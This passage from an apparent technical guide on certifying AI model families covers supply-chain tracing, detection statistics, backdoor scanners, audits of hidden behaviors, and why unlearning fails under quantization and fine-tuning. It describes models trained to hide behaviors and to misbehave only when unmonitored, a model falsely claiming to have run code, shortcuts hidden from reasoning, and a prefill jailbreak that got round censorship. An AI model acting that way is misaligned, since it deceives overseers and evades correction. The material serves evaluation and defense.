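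People using copies of a carrier may not hear that it has been found. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged. The flags were for flaws in the model files, such as code that can run when somebody loads the model, not for behaviors learned in training. How these models spread is still relevant, because people copy and adapt both kinds of model in the same ways.

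Of the flagged models, 136 had a total of 419 declared children, and only 43 of those children were also flagged. The other 376 may or may not be dangerous, since some developers may have switched to a safer file format and some models may never have been scanned. The study relied on declared parents, so it probably missed many children.

One flagged model, distilbert-student, had over 655,000 downloads and 24 fine-tuned children. Only four of the children had moved to the safer format, and the scanner had not checked most of them. The model's name also appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 online applications, and five of the repositories distributed ready-to-run software packages containing the model. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reuse spreads the exposure while the warnings stay attached to the original file. The recurring code patterns they examined showed no sign that developers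 checked where a model came from.

A certifier should search code repositories and software packages as well as model pages. If Heron-Law turns out to have the unwanted behavior, a warning on its page won't reach someone who installed a package that includes it. The list of descendants should include a contact for each one, so that somebody can pass the warning on.

### The finished list

The list should separate models that the certifier has confirmed as family members from those that might be, and from those that the certifier can't examine. It should also keep the candidates that the certifier has ruled out, with the reason, so that nobody has to investigate them again. For the Herons, part of it might look like this (the new entries are invented):

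| Entry | Status | Evidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron-Law-4bit | Known | Declared parent; weights match after rounding | Test for the behavior |
| Finch | Known | Developer's statement about its training data | Test for the behavior |
| Kestrel | Suspected | Fingerprint match; no declared parent | Compare weights |
| Dunlin, an adapter | Suspected | Its configuration names a private folder called "heron-v2" | Ask its developer |
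| The model in "heron-v2" | Unreachable | Known only from Dunlin's configuration | Ask Dunlin's developer for a copy |
| Heron-Tax | Unreachable | In the July 2025 snapshot, since deleted | Ask its developer for a copy |
| Private models made from Heron | Unreachable, number unknown | 3,100 downloads of Heron | Publish a notice asking users to report them |

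## Testing one model: what a negative result is worth

Suppose a tester sends Heron-Law-4bit 3,000 requests for database code, all in English, and the checker finds no unsafe query in the answers. This is good evidence against a model that writes unsafe queries regularly. It is weak evidence against a model that writes them in one answer out of 5,000, and no evidence against one that writes them only when people ask in Hindi.

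### What zero occurrences can rule out

Let *r* be the probability that a single response shows the behavior. A response is then clean with probability 1 − *r*, and *n* independent responses are all clean with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. So the chance of seeing the behavior at least once is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

For a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 responses, this comes to 0.95.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate after a clean result. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would have produced at least one occurrence 95% of the time. The limit is therefore the rate at which (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *r*) ≈ −3, and for small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is almost exactly −*r*, so

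*r* ≈ 3/*n*

If the behavior never appears in 3,000 responses, we can put its rate below about 1 in 1,000. The limit in the strong claim about the Herons is 1 in 10,000, and showing that a model meets it takes about 30,000 responses without the behavior. The limit applies separately to each of the 2,214 combinations of conditions, so testing one model in full would take about 66 million responses.

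The formula assumes that the responses are independent, but responses to the same prompt usually aren't. Suppose a model writes unsafe queries for only one request in 100, and then only a tenth of the time, so its average rate is 1 in 1,000. A tester who sends 3,000 different requests will see the behavior at least once with probability 0.95. A tester who sends 100 different requests 30 times each will see it with probability only 0.62, because there is a good chance that none of the 100 can trigger it.

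### Prompts that leave out the condition

The calculation also assumes that the test includes the conditions in which the behavior appears. Let *c* be the probability that it does, and let *r* now be the rate under those conditions. Test sensitivity is then

*c* × [1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ]

If *c* is 0.6, then testing 3,000 responses will detect a rate of 1 in 1,000 with probability 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. Testing ten times as many raises this only to 0.60, the maximum.

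If there is a 40% chance that none of the test prompts contains the condition, the tester needs different prompts rather than more of the same kind. This problem is easy to confuse with a milder one, in which the condition is present in 60% of the prompts. The behavior then only appears less often, and 5,000 responses are enough to bring the probability of detection back to 0.95.

The condition need not be an exotic trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses two behaviors in public models that nobody had deliberately planted. Google's Gemma 3 expresses apparent distress only after several rounds of conversation, so a test of single questions would miss it. Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. The team's ordinary test prompts did not reveal this, and only a large automated search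 had found prompts that did.

### A test that also came back negative on its controls

The outside replication that reproduced the blackmail result from Google DeepMind's distillation study also looked for a teacher with date confusion. Eight Gemma and Gemini 2.5 models each summarized 64 documents dated 2026. None doubted the date in any summary, even though these models believe the year is 2023 or 2024. For each model alone, 0 out of 64 puts the rate of doubting the date below about 5%.

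The researcher then ran the same test on three newer Gemini Flash models as positive controls. They also scored 0 out of 64. The researcher could not tell from the data whether these models also lacked the trait or the test was too weak to bring it out. If the trait appeared in 1 of every 100 documents, for example, a sample of 64 would include it less than half the time. Without the three extra models, the first eight results would have looked like reasonable evidence that the trait was absent.

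### Choosing positive controls

Those three models were not ideal controls, because nobody had confirmed that they showed the trait on this kind of task. Sumit and colleagues were stricter, using a Gemma teacher only if it refused at least 80% of prompts with the trigger and at most 20% without it. All the teachers passed easily. The team had already discarded an earlier run because the software failed to recognize the names of some stored weights and replaced them with random numbers without warning. A model damaged in this way would write no unsafe queries because it could not write anything useful, so a certifier should also check that every tested model can still write working code.

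Training a behavior into a model doesn't guarantee a usable control either. Kane and colleagues used seven models that other researchers had trained to have hidden behaviors, selected by preregistered criteria for how clearly they showed those behaviors. This made sense for their experiment, but a certifier who discards every model that shows the behavior only faintly will end up with controls whose behavior is easy to detect.

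Easy controls can make a test look much better than it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, such as inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's interests. Some models learned the behavior from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The team then trained all 56 models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI agent questioned each trained model and made ten guesses about its behavior.

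The agent's best tool had the model continue many pieces of raw text instead of answering as a chatbot. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, success averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat plain questioning by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tester who used only the first kind of model as a control could report a sensitivity of 87% for a test that finds perhaps a quarter of the second kind.

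An unmodified copy of Heron is a control that is easy to catch, because it writes unsafe queries for anybody who asks. A certifier could make harder ones by merging Heron with the repaired Heron-Law in different proportions, or by training copies to misbehave only in one language or after certain words. A separate team should make these controls, confirm that they work, and keep the conditions secret from the testers.

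Testers can also use controls with hidden conditions to estimate *c*. If each control misbehaves often enough under its own condition, testers will miss it mainly when their prompts leave that condition out. Finding 12 of 20 such controls would suggest that *c* is about 0.6, at least for carriers that resemble them. With few controls, the estimate is imprecise. A test that detects all of 10 controls could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%, by the same reasoning as for zero occurrences.

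### Searching for conditions that nobody has listed

To raise *c*, testers have to find conditions they hadn't thought of. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for topics a model refuses to discuss. The program writes the start of the model's answer, such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", and lets the model continue. Each new topic becomes the starting point for another list. Models sometimes invent entries, so the program checks each topic with six requests and counts it as refused if at least three fail.

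Rager and colleagues tested their search on Tulu 3, an open model whose published training data covers 36 kinds of request to refuse. The search found 83% of them, while asking the model directly found 77% with fewer prompts. Another of their results is more relevant to model families. Perplexity had fine-tuned a DeepSeek model to remove Chinese political censorship and found none left when it tested the model with a fixed set of questions. Rager and colleagues' search found censored topics in a copy of that model quantized to 8 bits, so a certifier who relied on Perplexity's result would have wrongly passed the copy.

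This kind of search suits refusals because one forbidden topic tends to lead to another, and the model can name them. It is unclear whether a similar search would work for unsafe queries.

Testers who suspect a trigger can vary its wording and position. Sumit and colleagues' student models mostly responded to a trigger only in the position where it had appeared in training. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) instead found that position made little difference in its models and that other trigger words also set off the behavior. Testers can't know in advance which kind of backdoor a model has, and trying the beginning, middle and end of a prompt only triples the number of prompts.

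A tester may be able to find a backdoor without guessing its exact trigger. In one of Sumit and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was a sentence about the regulatory climate. Students refused 96% of requests that included it, but also 56% of requests that included other sentences instead, such as one about the weather. A tester who knew nothing about the trigger could have found that backdoor by adding ordinary sentences to the prompts.

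Backdoor scanners try to find the trigger without requiring the tester to guess it. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack gets a model to reproduce training examples it has memorized, looks for recurring pieces of text, and ranks them by their effects on the model's outputs and internal workings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner a significant defensive result but notes that it offers no formal guarantee. The scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers and may miss ones that vary or depend on context. Its evaluation covered models with up to 14 billion weights, so its performance on larger ones is unclear.

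The scanner also depends on the model having memorized the examples that planted the behavior. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) checked this on its own backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorization. A negative scan may therefore mean only that the model didn't memorize those examples. The scanner is even less suited to the unsafe queries in the Heron example, which may not come from poisoned data.

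Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different detector. Using ordinary prompts, they train a clean public model to imitate the suspect's *activations*, the internal values it computes while reading a prompt. They then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. One suspect quoted Voldemort when a prompt expressed love for Harry Potter. The difference between the models was very large on these trigger prompts and small on prompts that resembled them but lacked the trigger.

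The detector ranked relevant prompts far above chance for all the planted backdoors. However, the researchers had specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The detector also produces a ranking for a person to inspect rather than a positive or negative result, so it has no simple miss rate. It seems more useful for suggesting prompts to try than for supporting a claim that a model has no backdoor.

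### How often an open-ended audit misses

Sheshadri and colleagues' agent had to find the behavior without any hint about what it was. It missed the behavior in 64.5% of runs with ordinary questioning and in 42.0% with the best tool.

Repeating the audit helps less than these averages suggest, because some behaviors are much harder to find than others. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five runs would find the behavior 89% of the time. Ordinary questioning uncovered an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs on one model that was skeptical of AI regulation. At that rate, five runs would find the behavior about 28% of the time. Changing the tool worked much better. Two of the other tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

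These miss rates are probably too high for the Herons, because a certifier knows which behavior to look for and because the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is much less capable than newer ones. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviors planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that arise more diffusely.

### When the visible sign falls and the behavior doesn't

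After extra training not to confess, the *AuditBench* models seldom did, but they still had their behaviors. A tester who asked them about those behaviors would have measured how well the training prevented confession.

The same thing can happen by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

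Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and actual shortcuts also rose by 26%. It would have left about 11 unmentioned at the start and about 46 at the end, yet anyone counting the words would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run, mentions stayed roughly constant after the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall.

A test for unsafe queries should therefore examine the code itself. If somebody tried to repair Heron-Law by penalizing comments such as "this skips the usual safety check", the comments could disappear while the unsafe queries remained.

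### Errors in grading

Testing somewhat more responses can make up for random grading errors. If a grader misses one occurrence in five, the probability of detecting a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 3,000 responses falls from 0.95 to 0.91, and about 750 more responses restore it. Systematic errors are worse because more responses don't correct them. A checker that recognizes unsafe queries only in Python will miss every one written in Java.

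The replication of Google DeepMind's study shows how unstable a grader can be. When a model graded 20,000 training answers for negative emotion, it flagged 1,011. Two more passes by the same grader brought the total to 1,988, although nearly all the additions were borderline. In one blackmail test, the only positive among 30 runs was a false positive, because the tested model had been writing emails as a different character, who was threatening his mistress.

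Testers should read every flagged response and a random sample of the others. They can also mix known examples of the behavior into the responses and count how many the grader flags.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when a prompt looks like part of a test. Kane and colleagues built five small models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their responses, and compared each with a control model trained to behave well regardless. They tried ten standard techniques for drawing out hidden behavior, collecting 100 responses per technique from each model, and could not tell the two groups apart. They succeeded only by partly retraining the models, which is a different kind of test. For carriers like these, a test whose prompts never suggest a lack of oversight has a *c* close to zero.

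Recognition can also raise the measured rate. A model that treats a scenario as a game may do things it would not do to real people.

Testers can partly address this by also running the model on requests from real users and comparing the results with those from the test set. If the unwanted behavior appears at substantially different rates, the test set is probably unrepresentative, whether or not the model recognized it as a test. They can also read the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that it didn't recognize the test. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

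### What a test report has to state

The table gives the minimum that a reader needs in order to judge a negative result, with invented results for Heron-Law-4bit.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron-Law-4bit, with its file hash and the date of the test |
| Behavior and grader | Unsafe database queries, as flagged by version 3 of the checker, which caught 190 of 200 known examples |
| Conditions | English requests, standard system prompt, 4-bit precision, no suspected triggers |
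| Responses | 32,000, each to a different request |
| Result | No unsafe queries, so the rate under these conditions is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence |
| Positive controls | Testers detected 12 of 20 without knowing their conditions |
| Searches for other conditions | One backdoor scan and one open-ended audit, both negative |
| Recognition of the test | No unsafe queries in 2,000 further requests from real users |
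| Not covered | Other languages, other system prompts, long conversations, triggers |

Based on the 20 controls, *c* is about 0.6, so the test's sensitivity for a carrier at the 1-in-10,000 limit is about 0.57. With so few controls, *c* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.81, and any calculation for the whole family should use that range as well as the single estimate. Without the controls, a reader couldn't tell whether the sensitivity was 0.57 or close to zero.

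## How unlearning is tested, and how removed behavior came back

The obvious way to check a repaired Heron-Law is to ask it for database code and count the unsafe queries. Researchers have tested most unlearning methods similarly, by measuring a model's answers right after unlearning. Many models did well on these tests, but the removed material came back when someone quantized the models or trained them a little more.

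### What the benchmarks measure

The best-known benchmarks test whether a model has lost particular knowledge. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng et al., 2024) contains 20 question-answer pairs, written by GPT-4, about each of 200 invented authors. A developer fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. The developer can also train a comparison model on only the remaining authors to see how a model that never saw the forgotten ones would answer.

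For each question about a forgotten author, TOFU calculates a *truth ratio*:

*R* = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded right answer)

A model that remembers the author has a low *R*. The benchmark's main score, *forget quality*, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the *R* values of the unlearned model with those of the comparison model. A high score means that the two sets are statistically indistinguishable, as *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) puts it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats any score above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting.

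That is a lenient standard, because a test with few questions can easily fail to detect a difference. Two authors provide only 40 questions. With 40 values from each model, the p-value drops below 0.05 only if the proportions of values below some level differ by about 30 percentage points or more. With 400 questions, a gap of about 10 points is enough.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods for removing real text, either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, from models with seven billion weights. It checked whether each model could still recite the text or answer questions about it, and whether the model still revealed that the text had been in its training data. It also checked whether the model kept its other abilities, and whether the method could handle large removals and repeated ones. Most of the methods reduced reciting and answering to some degree,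 but only one avoided severe leaks about the training data. Some methods leaked because they went too far. If unlearning makes a passage much less probable than similar text the model has never seen, that unusually low probability is evidence that the passage was in the training data.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model without this knowledge should score about 25%, so developers count a fall to about that level as success, provided the model still does well on other subjects.

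Scores like these were a reasonable place to start. When the concern is privacy or copyright, the harm comes from the answers themselves, so stopping a model from giving them solves much of the problem. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still treats lower overlap with the forgotten answers as a sign that a model is less able to reproduce them. But Maini and colleagues had already pointed out that a model may just be declining to answer. None of the four methods they tried was effective, even by their own measures.

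### How rounding can undo a repair

Suppose a quantized model can store only multiples of 0.1, and a repair changes three of Heron-Law's weights by 0.02 each (the numbers are invented).

| Weight | Before repair | After repair | Before repair, rounded | After repair, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

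After rounding, A and B are the same as they would have been without the repair. C was close to the midpoint between two storable values, so the repair changed which one it rounded to, and rounding made the change five times as large. If the gap between storable values is Δ, a change *δ* smaller than Δ affects the rounded value with a probability of about *δ*/Δ.

Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured how unlearning the MUSE news articles changed the weights of a Llama 2 model. Unlearning left 83% of the weights unchanged and changed the weights by about 0.00003 on average. Their 4-bit format had a step of about 0.268, so a change of average size had roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of moving a weight to a different rounded value. After rounding, more than 99.9% of the weights were the same in the unlearned model and the original.

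They used one step size for a whole matrix or model, which is coarse. Many quantization tools choose a separate step for each small block of weights. Even with a step of 0.01, only about 3 changes in 1,000 would survive rounding. Developers keep the changes small to protect the model's other abilities, so a small repair that scores well on the benchmarks may be especially easy to round away.

Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model and 400 TOFU questions. Three barely worked. The table shows the other four and a method that Khan and Sohel designed to survive rounding.

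| Method | Forgotten authors, 16-bit | Forgotten authors, 4-bit | Other authors, 16-bit | Other authors, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 26.2% | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| SCRUB | 3.7% | 21.2% | 52.6% | 52.4% |
| SalUn | 1.1% | 5.1% | 54.1% | 52.1% |
| GradDiff | 0.8% | 15.1% | 51.0% | 53.8% |
| DurableUn-SAF (their own) | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 4.7% |

GradDiff had the best score at 16 bits but the largest relative rebound at 4 bits. SalUn's 4-bit figure averaged 10.0% over three training runs, and the 5.1% that makes it look fairly durable came from a lucky run.

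These figures come from simulated 4-bit rounding of an adapter that held all the training, so they don't cover 4-bit models in general. When Khan and Sohel merged the adapter into the model and quantized the result to 4 bits with a standard tool, the forgotten answers did not return. Their 8-bit models were probably broken. Every method scored 0% on the forgotten authors at 8 bits, including three that had hardly worked and whose models answered 58–64% of those questions at 16 bits. Harmless rounding would have left those scores roughly unchanged. Khan and Sohel conclude from the 0% scores that 8-bit rounding is harmless, but if the models were broken, the scores don't show whether 8-bit copies are safe.

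DurableUn-SAF, in the last row, was the only method to earn Khan and Sohel's "durability certificate" in all three runs, and it did so by forgetting nearly everything. This was possible because the certificate required a low score on the forgotten authors at every precision but set no minimum score on the other authors.

### The DeepSeek model that was censored again

The best-known case outside a benchmark involves DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three non-Chinese models did not flag as unsafe. R1 usually skipped its reasoning and recited an official position, and it refused outright in about 3% of cases.

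In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version fine-tuned to answer such questions. According to Naseh and colleagues, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them. In *R1 1776*, Perplexity says it tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, graded by people and other models, to make sure it was fully "uncensored".

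Outside tests gave conflicting results. When Naseh and colleagues sent their 10,030 prompts to the model through Perplexity's API, it censored none of them. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) found that Perplexity's free version handled most sensitive questions with more nuance in English but had hardly changed in Chinese. When asked about Taiwan in Chinese, it still answered that the island "has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times".

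After their search found censored topics in an 8-bit copy of the model, Rager and colleagues gave 50 prompts from that search to the same model at 16 bits. It answered freely, in both English and Chinese, where the 8-bit copy had refused. They also saw similar censorship through Perplexity's own interface. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the 16-bit model but was serving the quantized one. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025.

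This mix-up may also explain the Chinese answers that China Media Project saw in March, although the training could have worked less well in Chinese. The mix-up is harder to reconcile with the 10,030 uncensored answers. Naseh and colleagues may have tested the model after the fix, or tested a different version, since Rager and colleagues studied a smaller, 70-billion-weight model built on Llama.

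Rager and colleagues chose the 50 prompts from a search of the 8-bit model, so the comparison exaggerates how much more often that model refuses in general. The paper shows that the difference exists but gives no refusal rates for either precision.

Nobody seems to have established why the censorship returned. *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, a forum discussion, offers some guesses. One is that the fine-tuning may have changed the weights by less than a rounding step, as in the three-weight example. That is less likely at 8 bits than at 4, because the steps are 16 times finer. Another is that DeepSeek trained R1 at 8-bit precision, so quantizing moves the weights back toward their original values, but this fits the full-size R1 better than the Llama-based model that Rager and colleagues tested. A good first test would be to measure how far Perplexity's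 training moved each weight.

### Sixteen steps of training

A *relearning test* trains a cleaned model briefly and measures how quickly the removed material returns. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to remove hazardous biology from an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. They then tried to recover it in 11 ways, five using only prompts and six altering the model's weights or activations. The table shows WMDP accuracy and a score for the quality of ordinary conversation for the original model and four of the removal methods.

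| Model | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best change to the model | Conversation (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

RR appeared to work very well when tested only with prompts. Fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy within 16 training steps, using 128 examples or fewer. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. TAR resisted nearly all the fine-tuning, but its model could barely hold a conversation.

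A plausible explanation is that these methods leave most of the knowledge in the model but keep the model from using it to answer. A small change can then restore that ability, while learning the biology from scratch would take far more data. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five examples from outside the forgotten material raised a model's WMDP biology score from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to its score of 64.4% before unlearning.

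Relearning tests may be useful even for models that nobody will fine-tune. In 64 of Che and colleagues' 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much of the removed behavior as the best prompt attack. The same was true of 60 of the 65 when fine-tuning was compared with a separate set of attacks that the UK AI Security Institute kept secret from most of the team. A certifier can't try every prompt, but if the behavior doesn't return after fine-tuning, that gives some reassurance about the untried prompts.

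### Looking inside the model

Examining a model's activations is another way to distinguish removal from suppression. The recent studies that do this most directly used image classifiers, where "forgetting" means no longer recognizing one class of picture, so their results may not carry over to language models.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates activations into many individual features, to find the features that the original model used for the forgotten class. They then inserted those features into the unlearned model partway through its calculation. One method had cut accuracy on bird pictures to 0%, and inserting the features restored it to 100%. Inserting features also restored recognition of the forgotten class for most of the other methods, at least in the deeper layers.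 Accuracy stayed at 0% for one method that reset some of the model's layers.

Retraining also failed this test. Jang and colleagues took a pretrained model and trained it on every class except birds. It recognized no birds, but inserting the features raised its accuracy on birds to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. They conclude that the pretrained model already contained knowledge of birds and that retraining did not remove it. That may be right, since the pretraining covered a huge range of pictures. But the test amplified the difference between the two models' features tenfold before inserting them, so the test itself may have produced the correct answers.

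In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) made a better comparison by training ten classifiers from scratch without the forgotten class, which showed how much such models differ among themselves. On pictures of the forgotten class, another classifier trained the same way had an average similarity of 0.80 to the ten, on a scale from 0 to 1. Three unlearned models that also scored 0% on the class had similarities of 0.60, 0.52 and 0.09. The original model, before any unlearning, had a similarity of 0.58.

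The models had clearly not become what they would have been without the class. However, a low similarity doesn't prove that a model retains what it learned about the class. The model that scored 0.09 was much less similar to the retrained classifiers than the original was, so unlearning had probably scrambled its activations. If a model falls within the range of the retrained ones, Yong and colleagues say only that they found no sign of a difference, and they don't count this as certifying that the class has been removed.

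### When the test teaches the answer

Feng and colleagues argue that relearning tests can mislead in both directions. First, a test may teach the model the knowledge it is meant to recover. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other invented authors it had never encountered, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, the tester would have reported that the removed knowledge had come back.

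Prompts can carry information too. One well-known attack adds a string of 100 tokens to every question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold

100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

After the attack, the model correctly answered roughly 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions. Stating that many answers takes about 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain them. This seems less likely, because the attackers had optimized the string on fewer than ten questions. To support their argument, Feng and colleagues built a string that raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. But that model had not unlearned anything, so the string may just have helped it use what it already knew.

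Relearning tests can also miss knowledge that is still there. Feng and colleagues found that relearning usually needed fewer examples when they were in the same format as the unlearning data, such as multiple-choice questions or full papers. The 100-token attack recovered nearly all the original accuracy when the model chose a letter, but very little when the researchers scored the text of the answers. A certifier who doesn't know how a developer carried out a repair could therefore choose data or a scoring method that misses the remaining knowledge, and wrongly pass the model.

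I don't think these objections show that the unlearning methods worked. It is hard to believe that one training step taught a model a quarter of a specialist biology exam. The first objection also mostly doesn't apply to quantization, because rounding gives the model no new data. But a certifier can't determine how much of the behavior was there all along just from an increase after training.

### The missing comparison

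The remedy is to give the same treatment to a model that never had the behavior. If both models change equally, the treatment taught it to them. Only the extra change in the cleaned model is evidence that something remained:

remaining effect = (increase in the cleaned model) − (increase in the comparison model)

Suppose a tester fine-tunes the repaired Heron-Law on 50 programs, a few of them unsafe, and its rate of unsafe queries rises from 0% to 30%. The same training could affect the comparison model in very different ways (the results are invented):

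| Comparison model's rate after training | Remaining effect | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 2 points | The programs taught the habit |
| 3% | 27 points | The repair had mostly suppressed it |

Training results vary by chance, so the tester should repeat both treatments several times. The unrepaired Heron-Law should get the treatment too, as a positive control.

Finding the comparison model is the hard part. TOFU provides one by design, because it tests knowledge of fictional writers that a model wouldn't have seen before. Heron picked up its habit while its developer was training it from scratch, so a true comparison would mean training Heron again without whatever caused the habit, which is expensive even if the developer knows the cause. A saved copy from before the habit appeared might do instead, or a similar model from another company, though that model would differ from Heron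 in many other ways. The comparison can go wrong, as it did with the retrained bird classifier, which was a poor example of a model that hadn't seen birds because it started from one that probably had.

Measures of forgetting also need to be checked on models whose exposure to the target knowledge is known. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested 13 measures on models that handle images and text, some of which they had deliberately exposed to that knowledge. The statistical test behind TOFU's forget quality was best at telling exposed models from unexposed ones, but it did less well when they checked whether its results held up under quantization and relearning. BLEU, a simple measure of word overlap, was the most reliable overall.

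### Knowledge and behavior

TOFU, MUSE and WMDP measure a model's knowledge, but the certificate for the Herons concerns their behavior. A model can have the knowledge to write an unsafe query but write one only when somebody asks for an example. A good programming assistant needs this knowledge to warn people. Removing it could even make the model write unsafe queries more often, because they are the simplest kind to write and a model without knowledge of the danger would be less likely to avoid them.

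The unwanted behavior in DeepSeek-R1 was a refusal to use knowledge the model still had. Rager and colleagues could get it to describe the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests by starting its reasoning with "I know that." Naseh and colleagues used a similar opening, repeated when necessary, and got past the censorship on 97.86% of their prompts. GPT-4.1 compared the resulting answers with those from R1 1776, Perplexity's version of the model, and judged the original model's answer more accurate in 58% of cases. Perplexity's task was to change when the model used its knowledge, so a test of that knowledge would not have measured whether Perplexity had succeeded.

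For a habit, the result of a relearning test depends on what the tester trains the model to do. Training it to write unsafe queries mostly measures how fast it learns, and almost any capable model would learn. If unsafe queries return after the model is trained on contracts or ordinary code, that is much better evidence that the repair only suppressed them.

### A set of changes for each cleaned model

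A certifier should alter every cleaned model in the ways its users are likely to alter it, then test the altered versions. Perplexity's page for R1 1776 lists 12 quantized versions, 11 fine-tuned ones, one merge and one adapter, which suggests starting with quantization and fine-tuning. The set of tests below is a proposal for the repaired Heron-Law, and no standard requires it.

| Change | How to apply it | Altered models |
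|---|---|---|
| Quantization | To 8 and 4 bits, with the tools people actually use | 2 |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Contracts or general conversation, three runs | 3 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary code | Public code that nobody has selected for safety, three runs | 3 |
| Fine-tuning, then quantization | Each of the code-trained models, rounded to 4 bits | 3 |
| Merging | With Heron-Nurse, in equal parts and at 30/70 | 2 |
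| Pruning | Setting the least important weights to zero to make the model smaller | 1 |

If users distribute the repair as an adapter, the tester should quantize both the separate adapter and the merged file, because Khan and Sohel's results differed between the two. The tester should also run the usual check that each altered model can still write working code, because a model as damaged as DurableUn-SAF's would otherwise pass.

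The comparison model should go through the same changes except merging, because averaging it with Heron-Nurse would give it Heron's habit. That makes 26 altered models, and testing them at 30,000 responses each takes 780,000 responses for a single combination of language, system prompt and trigger. A tester could begin with a few thousand responses per model and stop as soon as a model clearly fails.

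Deliberately training the model on unsafe queries is a useful stress test, but a bad result shouldn't automatically count as a failure. A failure under quantization is different, because users will quantize the model without meaning any harm. If the repaired Heron-Law passes at 16 bits and fails at 4, its certificate can still cover the 16-bit file, but the certifier should presume every 4-bit copy is a carrier until someone tests it.

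## Evidence from the way the behavior was removed

A test of a repaired model can always miss something, such as a trigger that nobody thought of. Suppose Heron's developer finds the documents from which Heron learned to write unsafe queries, deletes them and trains a new Heron from scratch. The new model can't have learned anything from documents it never received, no matter which prompts the testers leave out. This evidence comes from the removal procedure, so it has different weaknesses from a test.

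### Retraining without the offending data

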